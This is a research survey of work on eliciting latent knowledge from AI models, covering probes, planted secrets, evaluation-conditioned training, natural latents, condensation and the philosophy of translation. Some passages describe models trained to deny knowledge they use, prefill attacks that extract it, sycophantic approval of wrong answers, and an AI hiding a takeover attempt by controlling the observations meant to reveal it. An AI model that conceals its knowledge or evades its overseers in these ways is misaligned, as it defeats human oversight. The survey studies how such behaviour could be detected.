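In a second line of work, researchers built models whose errors they controlled. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers trained probes in contexts where the model answered truthfully and tested them in Bob's contexts. This reproduces part of the ELK problem, because what the model is about to say matches the truth in the probe's training contexts but not in Bob's. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than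 those in its training set.

That is good evidence that a probe can learn the truth when a dishonest alternative fits its training data equally well. But the experimenters knew all the answers, and the model had presumably learned them in much the same terms people use, so the result gives little evidence about a predictor with unfamiliar concepts.

### Models with planted secrets

In 2025 researchers began to plant secrets in models and test which methods could uncover them. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model without access to its internals and by reading its activations with methods that included sparse autoencoders.

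In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later trained three families of models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective methods in every setting were prefill attacks, in which the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model complete it. These attacks are practical because they require no access to activations, but this also shows how different the test is from the SmartVault. The model can already put its secret into words, so the researcher has to overcome its denial rather than translate an unfamiliar concept.

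*MechELK* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders and interventions to locate the parts of a model that carry a piece of knowledge, uses probes to check that the link is not a coincidence, and changes the activations to bring the knowledge out. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows, whereas other methods train an external decoder to put activations into words. The persona can use the model's own internal states, but it is still a trained reporter, so it might still report what a person would believe instead of what the model knows.

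### Evaluation-conditioned training

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that the labels will be imperfect and tell the model how they are imperfect. Every training prompt describes the evaluator whose standards determine the feedback. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training prompts. In the vault example, training prompts would say the guard sees only the picture, and later prompts would say the guard can see inside the vault. The hope is that the model has learned to give the answer the described evaluator would approve, and will use its own knowledge to work out what a well-informed evaluator would approve.

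For their first experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts written from four slanted perspectives, two progressive and two conservative. They trained one version with the correct perspective labeled in each prompt, one with no labels, and one with random labels. On 1,350 new pairs of prompts, the version trained with correct labels was even-handed 64.8% of the time when asked for an unbiased perspective, compared with 49.8% for the version without labels and 49.4% for the one with random labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the correct labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost in the slanted training. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers and the closely related Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the size of the effect as only indicative.

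The second experiment is closer to ELK. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and approving it earned s, the evaluator's "suggestibility", which varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The labelled prompts gave s as a percentage of its maximum, from 33% to 100%, and the final test used 0%.

| Version | False approvals | Accuracy |
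|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The false approvals seem to be measured as a share of all problems, since they and accuracy add up to almost 100%. About half the proposed answers were wrong, so the original model must have approved nearly all the wrong ones. The average for the correctly labelled version combines two different outcomes. The model learned to use the label in six of nine training runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

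The reward rule also makes this test easier than it appears. In half the training range, where s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than approving it. The model had therefore been trained with some evaluators who rewarded honesty, and only had to continue the trend. Without labels, s averaged 1, so approving and rejecting a wrong answer earned the same reward on average, which gave the model little incentive to change. In the SmartVault, by contrast, no evaluator in training can reward a true report of hidden tampering.

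The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among the prize entries. The idea is to train a model on judgements from a series of ever better evaluators, numbered 1 to N, with each judgement labelled by its evaluator's number. The model may learn how the training data depend on this number. If it then receives the number of an evaluator that could never have produced any data, it may treat the number as a mistake or behave unpredictably. Harris and colleagues discuss the same objection. They expect a model to take the description of an evaluator at least partly at face value, because training favours learning about evaluators from any available source, but they are uncertain.

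### Where ARC's research stands

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned from training reporters to explaining how networks produce their outputs. Its idea most directly connected with ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for an unusual reason. In the vault example, the picture usually shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If it shows one because someone has tampered with the camera, the picture is the same but has a different cause. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's account from 2026, reports that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

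Most current work addresses a simpler task, estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs, but this assumes that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. ARC conjectures that every architecture has a method that avoids this assumption and does at least as well as random sampling, averaged over random weights. It has found one for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain learned structure that the method must account for.

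Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets. He considers the first, that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, very likely. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks it studies.

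Success would still leave part of ELK unsolved. Christiano expects a good estimator to answer questions such as how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. Those answers would expose many attempts by an AI to seize control, but not one hidden so well that the investigation would find nothing. To detect such an attempt, people would have to ask what caused their observations, and the AI may be able to control those observations, as with the SmartVault's camera.

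## When is a translation guaranteed to exist?

We can train a direct translator for a human concept only if that concept is a function of the AI's internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when a person could be sure of this while knowing almost nothing about those variables. As in the earlier example of the biased die, Alice and Bob make the same predictions from different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his turns out to be.

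### The natural latent conditions

Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, so each describes the world with a probability distribution and updates it by the rules of probability. Both predict two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of coin flips. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with Λᴮ, each of which may consist of many variables.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on the observables: every pair of values for X₁ and X₂ has the same probability in both models. The agents may disagree about anything else. Each latent variable must also mediate between the observables, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value:

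P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, early rolls of a die help someone predict later ones only if they don't already know the die's bias. The bias is a mediator because the rolls are independent once it is known. This independence only has to hold within each agent's own model.

A variable R is redundant if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, the colour of a bicycle frame is roughly redundant across small patches of the frame in a photograph, since any one of them reveals it. A natural latent is a variable that is both redundant and a mediator.

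### The two theorems

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. In the exact case, the proof takes a few lines. Let Λ be a mediator and fix one of its values, λ. Given λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both of them equal R. For any value r, therefore,

P(R = r | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = r and f₂(X₂) = r | λ) = P(R = r | λ)²

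Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so R has a single possible value once λ is fixed, which means R is a function of Λ.

Now suppose Alice's latent variable is natural. It is redundant, so she can compute it as f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂) and always get the same answer. Bob gives the observables the same probabilities as Alice does, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal in his model too. His latent variable is a mediator, so by the theorem it determines hers.

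By the second theorem, Alice has this guarantee only if her variable is a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. It counts as a mediator because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. If Alice's variable is a function of anything Bob might use, it must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant. Wentworth and Lorell already assumed that it mediates, so it is a natural latent.

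The guarantee comes from redundancy. Mediation makes it useful, because redundancy alone would allow a constant, which is trivially a function of everything. The guarantee covers only translation from Bob's variable to Alice's, since Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's leaves out. If both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other, and they differ only in how the agents label the values.

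The choice of observables determines which concepts the guarantee covers. Suppose two cameras film the vault, each picture has its own random specks, and any tampering makes both pictures wrong about whether the diamond is there. The pictures share only z, whether they show a diamond, so z is a natural latent over them. Neither picture reveals y, whether the diamond is there. Any agent whose latent variable explains why the pictures match must therefore have z in some form, but it need not have y. This is a serious limitation for eliciting latent knowledge, because y is the kind of fact people want to elicit.

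### Errors in bits

Real concepts rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a variable falls short. The conditional entropy H(R | X) is the average number of bits needed to tell R to someone who already knows X. It is zero when X determines R. The redundancy error ε_red is a bound on both H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂). The mediation error ε_med is the number of bits that one observable still reveals about the other once Λ is known. The first theorem then becomes

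H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The worked example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, so ε_med = 0. The first batch's median is determined by the first batch and nearly determined by the second, because the same side usually comes up more often in both.

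The exception is a coin that is almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within roughly 0.03. The bias has a probability of about 0.06 of lying within 0.03 of one half. When it does, the first median is close to a toss-up and takes about one bit to report, so the error is roughly 0.06 bits (0.058 by exact calculation). By the theorem, the bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits. Adding the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound to 0.058, because one of them is zero. The true value of H(R | Λ) is about 0.041 bits, so the theorem is not far off here.

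Carol's median is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. Even if we know that both batches came up mostly heads, each batch still tells us more about the other, since 900 heads in one suggests about 900 in the other.

An average in bits can be small even when two concepts differ in rare cases, however important those cases are. Suppose there is a scale under the diamond in the vault, so that the observables are the picture, z, and the scale's reading, y. If tampering happens one day in a hundred, as before, H(y | z) is 0.081 bits. Both y and z then qualify as natural latents over the picture and the scale, with an error not much larger than Carol's. By this measure they are nearly the same concept, although they differ on every day of tampering.

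### Where natural latents exist

The temperature of a gas is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example. A gas at equilibrium in a closed container can be divided into chunks that are small compared with the container but still contain many molecules. Measuring any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is approximately redundant. It is also an approximate mediator, because collisions scramble the motion of the molecules. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk are almost useless for predicting the details of a distant chunk. The same reasoning applies over time. If a system keeps one property and scrambles everything else, that property is roughly a natural latent between its early and late states.

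An exact natural latent exists only when some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observables are otherwise independent. Very little noise is enough to break this condition. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of a fair bit X₁ and a copy X₂, which random chance sometimes replaces with a fresh fair bit:

| Chance of replacement | Bits that both observers can extract with certainty | Mutual information |
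|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.955 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.714 |

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. Adding 1% noise hardly reduces it, but the two observers can then no longer compute any informative quantity on which they are certain to agree. A variable that fully explains the correlation, called an exact mediator, can also need more bits than the mutual information. For a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the mutual information is 0.531 bits, but the simplest exact mediator needs 0.873. An exact natural latent exists only when the mutual information equals the number of bits both observers can extract and also the number a full explanation needs.

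Approximate natural latents also have a minimum error, which *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates for some cases. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one long run of flips from the same coin. The coin's bias explains everything their runs have in common. But seeing Bob's run would double Alice's sample and halve the variance of her estimate of the bias, giving her half a bit of information however long the runs are. The bias is therefore always about half a bit short of fully redundant. For two nearly identical bell-curve measurements, a latent variable that leaves some of the correlation unexplained can reduce the larger of the two errors (unexplained correlation and lack of redundancy) to about a fifth of a bit, but no lower.

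Half a bit matters little if the runs are long enough to determine the bias to ten or twenty bits, but it matters a lot if the concept is a single yes-or-no fact. These calculations also allow a latent variable to contain some randomness of its own, which Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition does not. It is an open problem whether a variable without such randomness can always do about as well, and Wentworth and Lorell have offered $500 for a solution.

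### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables, but most concepts concern only some of what a person observes. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) handles many overlapping concepts at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk, where clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, a separate notebook on differential equations with both tags avoids fetching the same material twice.

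In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables X₁, …, Xₙ, and the notebooks are latent variables Y_S, where S is the set of given variables to which Y_S contributes. The latent variables that contribute to Xᵢ must together determine Xᵢ. For a set of questions B, the conditioned score is

score(B) = Σ H(Y_S | all Y_T where T contains S and is larger)

where the sum covers every S that overlaps B. The conditioning reflects the fact that a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook always fetches the more general ones too, so the specialised notebook need not repeat them. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every B.

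*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools, and each of three tokens is then one of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Together, tokens 1 and 2 contain three bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word.

| How the information is filed | Bits fetched for tokens 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
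| Each token separately, with the topic repeated in each | 4 |
| Topic under all three tokens, each word choice under its own token | 3 |
| Topic under tokens 2 and 3 only, with token 1 stored whole | 4 |

The third arrangement contains the right concept but stores it at the wrong tokens, so a clerk who fetches tokens 1 and 2 reads the topic twice.

Eisenstat's agreement theorem applies to two perfect condensations of the same given variables. For any set S of those variables, the latent variables for S and all larger sets containing S in either condensation together determine the corresponding collection in the other. Individual latent variables may not match, because the two condensations may divide the same information differently between smaller and larger sets. A weaker version of the theorem holds for nearly perfect condensations, where information may also leak into neighbouring sets.

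Natural latents are the special case in which only one latent variable is shared. The topic is an example, since each token reveals it and the tokens are independent once it is known. Filing a natural latent under all the observables, and whatever remains of each observable under that observable alone, gives a perfect condensation. Two natural latents give two such condensations, so the agreement theorem implies that each latent determines the other.

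Some data have no perfect condensation. The vault's variables x, y and z are an example if the four situations are equally common. Any two of them are independent, so no informative variable is a function of each one separately, and nothing can go in a shared notebook. Three separate notebooks take three bits, but x, y and z together contain only two because any two determine the third. Demski raises the general problem and adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, so a clerk may have to do any amount of work after fetching the notebooks.

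The theory provides no algorithm for finding a good condensation either. Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting features from language models. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible improvement over storing each token separately. On 50,000 openings of children's stories, it beat principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which activations vary most. Principal component analysis did better on a task where the model had to recognise which of 50 words had come up again. The sparse autoencoder used up its features on single words, while principal component analysis divided the 50 words into large groups. These results suggest that the score measures something useful, but Kirchner did not test the agreement theorem itself, for example by checking whether two separately trained autoencoders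 put the same concepts in the same places.

### Equal predictions and a stronger AI

The assumption of equal predictions looks doubtful when Bob is an AI that predicts better than any human, but it is more plausible in some domains than in others. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines predicting the velocity of one particle in a box of gas after a long time. Anyone without near-perfect knowledge of the starting conditions can do no better than a standard distribution that depends on the gas's average energy. A superintelligence would use the same distribution as a physicist unless it could simulate the whole box exactly.

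Elsewhere the predictions would be close at best, and close predictions do not guarantee a translation. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell give a counterexample with two strings of a million bits each, the input and output of a communication channel. One agent, Alice, is almost certain that the output copies the input, while another, Bob, is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By the usual measure, their distributions are only about 50 bits apart, because 50 bits of evidence would convert either agent to the other's view. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit string and Bob's is empty, even though both satisfy the natural latent conditions almost perfectly.

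Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix, which is to construct the latent variable by redrawing each observable at random given the others. In the counterexample, the agents' latent variables still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the strings. The general bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

One reply to the counterexample is that concepts ought to be this sensitive. For example, a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can completely change how researchers model the brain. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) points out that agents who predict different things can settle the disagreement by experiment. Alice and Bob could make their predictions converge by looking at both strings once, but one of them would have to abandon a concept. If that agent's goals included the concept, the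 agent would face an ontological crisis like the ones de Blanc described.

### Dividing the world and finding the map

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, because the division can change the natural latent. For example, a record might contain four random digits, where the third repeats the first and the fourth repeats the second. If X₁ is the first half and X₂ is the second half, the natural latent is the pair of repeated digits. If X₁ is the first and third digits and X₂ is the second and fourth, X₁ and X₂ are independent and the natural latent is empty.

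Condensation has the same weakness. Demski notes that Eisenstat avoids calling the given variables "observables" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. Kirchner ran into this problem when the given variables were positions in random twelve-token passages from the web. No method found shared concepts worth storing, probably because nothing in such passages consistently falls at a particular position. Grammatical units might have worked better as variables, but someone would have had to choose them.

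The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't show how to find it, even when every assumption holds. Suppose Bob stores X₁ in encrypted form. The encrypted version still determines X₁, so it is a mediator, and Alice's natural latent is a function of it. But she may have no practical way to compute that function without the key. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. For a neural network, researchers would also have to work out which activations to use as Bob's latent variable, and check that these explain the dependence between the chosen observables.

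### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which is broader than either theorem, is that many kinds of minds learning about the same world will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. If this is true, an AI's frame would contain recognisable counterparts of many human concepts, and ontology identification would be much easier.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect natural latents to be among these concepts. First, every other mediator determines a natural latent, so it is the smallest complete explanation of what the observables have in common. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel should therefore tend to store it. Second, a natural latent contains everything available from each observable alone, so a system that must cope with losing some of its inputs should tend to track it. Wentworth and Lorell also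 note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that the babies have already picked out the candidate meanings, and that separately trained networks often seem to develop similar representations.

The theorems guarantee that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's whole latent variable, but Bob may not represent that concept separately, just as System B has no variable for the diamond. The arguments from narrow channels and lost inputs are meant to show that he would, but they are intuitions about what efficient systems will do, and Wentworth and Lorell do not prove them.

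Soares had independently arrived at the hope behind the hypothesis, but was unimpressed by the mathematics in an earlier version he reviewed. Its main theorem required infinitely many variables, and he could not find a version that behaved well for a finite number. He objected that there are only finitely many windows. He also worried that defining a window by what someone could infer about it from other windows was circular, since this requires already knowing which things are windows. And he did not see how even a repaired theorem would lead from conserved quantities in physics to concepts like "window" or "tree".

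The later work answers the first of these objections. When Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents, they acknowledged that a good treatment of approximation had been "a major piece missing previously", and the 2025 theorems need only two observables. The circularity objection now applies to the choice of observables. On the third objection, the worked examples are still mostly coins, dice and gases, and nobody has shown that "window" satisfies the conditions with a small error.

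Another objection is that the world contains natural latents at every scale, and most of them don't interest people. An agent could develop endless concepts for obscure species of microbes, and the theory would not single out the few concepts that matter for communication or alignment. The usual answer is that agents can focus on the latents that are natural over much larger regions of the world. That helps with temperature and perhaps with trees, but the size of a latent's region is a poor guide to how much people care about that latent.

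*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a more technical problem with scale. In a picture of a tree, one latent variable might describe the overall shape and another the shape of a branch. If the tree is much larger than the branch, measurements outside the branch still reveal the overall shape, and the two concepts separate cleanly. If the branch makes up much of the tree, the remaining measurements no longer reveal the overall shape, and the theorem can't match two observers' concepts one to one.

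Two models can satisfy the required independence conditions exactly even if their variables do not match one to one. For example, an observer can summarise a random walk, which moves one step up or down at each moment, by recording its position at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on. Another observer can divide the walk at slightly different points. A few variables from one model are still enough to estimate each variable in the other with reasonable confidence. Eisenstat suspects that relations of this kind may still be unique enough to be informative, but has not yet found a general theorem that covers them. According to Demski, Eisenstat also considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat prefers to look for what different agents' concepts have in common, although his own theorem, like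 Wentworth's, gives conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct.

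## How many different translations fit the same evidence?

Even when a correct translation exists, many others may fit the evidence equally well. Philosophers studied this problem in human languages long before anyone proposed training a reporter on a neural network.

### Rabbits, cats and cherries

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations. Even if the speaker agrees exactly when the linguist would agree to "Rabbit?", this doesn't show that the word refers to rabbits. It might refer to undetached parts of rabbits, brief stages in a rabbit's life, or the single scattered object that all rabbits make up, since all of these are present whenever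 a rabbit is.

Pointing can't settle which translation is right, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of the rabbit and a stage of its life. To point at an ear and then a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai, the linguist must first translate "the same". If "gavagai" means a rabbit part, the linguist can translate the speaker's "is the same as" as "belongs to the same animal as", and the speaker's answer is correct under either translation. Two translations can therefore match on whole sentences but give the words in them different meanings.

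According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine held that there is nothing more to meaning than observable behaviour. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that linguists lack the evidence to tell.

Hilary Putnam made a more general argument. Let π be a permutation, a rule that swaps the objects in the world around one for one. Reinterpret a language so that a name for the object a now refers to π(a), and a word that applied to the things in a set P now applies to the things in π(P). Since

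a is in P exactly when π(a) is in π(P),

every sentence is as true or false as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* recounts Putnam's example, which works in every possible world and not just the actual one. Putnam defines "cats\*" and "mats\*" case by case:

| Situation | Cats\* are | Mats\* are | Is a cat\* on a mat\*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | Yes |
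| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | Yes |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | No |

"A cat is on a mat" is true in the same situations whether "cat" means cats or cats\*. So knowing exactly when each sentence would be true is not enough to work out what the words refer to. According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, Putnam's aim was to threaten metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is the way it is independently of how anyone describes it. He did not conclude that "cat" might really mean cherries.

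### What could fix the right interpretation?

A natural reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that "cause" can be reinterpreted just as "cat" can. Lewis (1984) argued in *Putnam's Paradox* that this answer confuses a constraint with a description of it. If reference has to follow causes, a correct interpretation must match words to the things that actually cause their use. Making the sentence "reference follows causes" true by changing what "causes" means is not enough. Most philosophers seem to agree with Lewis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though it is an open question whether newer versions of Putnam's argument avoid the objection.

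Causes may rule out cherries, but it is less clear that they rule out rabbit parts, which are involved whenever a rabbit prompts someone to speak. Lewis preferred to constrain the referents themselves. Some classes of things are more natural than others. For example, green things have more in common than "grue" things, which are green until some date and blue afterwards. On his view, the best interpretation makes most of what people say true while using classes that are as natural as possible. This rules out cats\*, but only if there are facts about which classes are natural, and Lewis took some of these facts as basic. Natural latents offer a test for one kind of naturalness, at least where their conditions hold.

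Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter should be charitable, treating speakers as rational and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Charity rules out translations that make the speaker's beliefs absurd, but it can't rule out Putnam's permutations, because they leave the truth of every sentence unchanged. Davidson accepted that several interpretations would remain and considered this harmless, like measuring temperature on different scales.

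Davidson's comparison works if the rival interpretations agree on everything anyone might need to know. A linguist who takes "gavagai" to mean a rabbit part, and adjusts the rest of the language to match, will still expect a rabbit whenever speakers report one. But in the vault example, y and z, the rival translations of "the diamond is present", disagree whenever someone has tampered with the camera.

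### A reporter that makes the teacher's answers true

Eliciting latent knowledge would remain unsolved even if training could guarantee that a reporter translates honestly. An honest reporter, in this sense, has a dictionary from human words to the predictor's internal states and always gives the answer that is true according to that dictionary. But training would also choose the dictionary. Because the human teacher is the only source of feedback, training would favour a dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true, whether or not it is the intended one. For example, if the guard always trusts the picture, a dictionary that translates "the diamond is present" as z makes all the guard's answers true according to the dictionary, even when the guard is wrong about the diamond.

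More questions and a penalty on complexity would remove dictionaries that rely on coincidences, such as one that translates "diamond" as the predictor's representation of eggs. But other unintended dictionaries might remain. If the predictor models the people who watch the vault, the reporter could translate "the diamond is present" as the predictor's variable for "the guard believes the diamond is present". Or the reporter could make a new dictionary for each question by predicting the teacher's answer and then finding an interpretation that makes it true. Similarly, Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. It is unclear why training would produce such a roundabout reporter, since giving the teacher's answer directly would take less work.

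One proposed remedy is to train the reporter on explanations from people who study how networks compute. They would explain specified parts of the predictor, starting with small ones, so that the reporter learns to base its answers on what those parts do. These experts have evidence that Quine's linguist lacked, because they can inspect and change every activation. But their methods may not be good enough yet, and the reporter would copy their systematic mistakes.

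Another proposal is to follow each of the predictor's concepts from the moment it appears in training. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. Similarly, if researchers introduced pictures of cats at a known point in training, they could look for a new internal variable that responded to cats, then track it as the predictor grew. Tracking it would be much harder if the predictor later reorganised its concepts all at once.

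Even the intended translation may be too coarse. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people then kept a piece of jadeite in a vault, and some process turned it into nephrite. A reporter could truthfully tell them that the jade was still there, even if they valued it for something that nephrite lacks. The suggested solution is for the reporter to check its answer against many more precise versions of the human concept, and to warn people when the answer depends on which version is used. But if the predictor's knowledge is far beyond human science, most answers might come with warnings. People would then have to trust the predictor blindly or limit it to plans they understood.

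### Identifiability

Statisticians ask the same question about latent variables. Two models are observationally equivalent if they give the observed variables the same probability distribution. Latent variables are identifiable up to a class of changes if, for any two observationally equivalent models that satisfy the assumptions, a change in that class turns one model's latent variables into the other's. Whether latent variables are identifiable therefore depends on which variables are observed, what is assumed and which changes count as harmless.

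| Identifiable up to | What can differ between two equivalent models | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Order and separate recoding | The order of the variables and the scale of each | One variable for each concept |
| Blocks | The order of the blocks and the variables inside each | One block for each concept or group of concepts |
| A linear map | Each variable can be a weighted sum of the other model's variables | Any concept that a linear probe can read |
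| Any invertible map | Anything except the total information | The total information |

Zaghw and colleagues work out which changes preserve the results of interventions on blocks of variables, where each block determines one concept. Researchers can recode the variables inside each block and then reorder them without breaking any causal interpretation of this kind, as long as they keep track of where each block has gone. Any other invertible change breaks at least one such interpretation, though it may leave others intact.

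### When coins are fair

The two-bit vault shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Suppose x (tampering) and y (diamond present) are independent fair coins. Then (x, y) takes each of its four values a quarter of the time, and so does (x, z). Researchers therefore can't tell from the statistics whether y or z is one of the original variables, however many unlabelled states of System B they collect.

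Biased coins break the tie. If x is 1 with probability 0.9 and y is 1 with probability 0.8, then

P(z = 1) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

The variable z now depends on x. It is 1 with probability 0.2 when x is 1, and 0.8 when x is 0. Someone who assumes the original variables are independent can therefore rule out x and z as the original pair, and recover y by computing x XOR z.

*Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields* (Yeredor, 2010) proves this for any number of independent binary variables mixed by an invertible combination of XORs. The mixture determines the originals, apart from their order, if and only if none of them is a fair coin. The originals can be found by looking for the combinations with the lowest entropy, because mixing independent coins gives a more random result. In this example, the entropies are 0.47 bits for x, 0.72 for y and 0.83 for z.

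The version of the vault used earlier fails this test. In that version, someone tampers on one day in a hundred, but the diamond is present half the time, so y is a fair coin. Then z is also a fair coin and is independent of x, so (x, z) has exactly the same distribution as (x, y). We therefore can't tell from the unlabelled data whether y or z is the diamond.

Assuming independence can also lead to the wrong answer. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera on 10% of days, in a way that keeps the picture showing a diamond 80% of the time, as it does on other days. Since tampering inverts the picture, the diamond is present on 80% of days without tampering but only 20% of days with it. Tampering and the picture are then independent, and both are biased away from 50%, but tampering and the diamond are not independent. A method that looks for independent variables would therefore choose the picture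 over the diamond. This case is more realistic than one where tampering and the diamond are independent, because tampering and theft usually go together.

### Disentanglement

A representation is disentangled if each of its variables tracks one factor that varies in the data, such as the colour or position of an object. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning such representations from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data.

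Two factors are enough to see why. Let a and b be independent and follow the standard bell curve (the normal distribution). Define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Then u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any process that generates images from a and b can be rewritten to generate the same distribution of images from u and v. A learner that sees only the images can't determine which pair they were originally generated from. A representation that separates a from b also mixes u with v.

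The theorem covers any two or more independent continuous factors, even if they don't follow a bell curve. Each factor can be stretched until it does, rotated together with the others, and stretched back. Locatello (2021) explains in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that the mixing can be so complete that changing any one of the original factors changes every variable in the alternative description.

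The bell curve plays much the same role here as the fair coin in the vault, a parallel Yeredor draws. Factors known to have been mixed linearly can be recovered as long as no more than one of them follows a bell curve. Limiting the number of bell curves doesn't help once the mixing can be nonlinear, because of the stretching.

Disentanglement may still be possible in practice despite the theorem. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that a well-chosen learner can exploit. The learner's assumptions must narrow down the solutions, and the remaining solutions must be correct for the data. Locatello and colleagues found in experiments that the methods did enforce the properties they were designed to encourage, but that apparently nobody could identify the well-disentangled models without labels. Models with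 more disentangled representations also did not seem to need fewer examples to learn later tasks.

### What breaks the tie

Labels can help even if they don't describe the concept itself. Suppose the diamond is present on 80% of days during exhibitions and 20% of days at other times, and that exhibitions take up half the year. Over the whole year y is a fair coin, so y and z can't be distinguished. But within each season y is biased, so someone who knows the season can see that z depends on x and rule z out, as long as tampering is equally common in both seasons and independent of where the diamond is. Data from two environments, such as two vaults where the diamond is present at different rates, would work equally well.

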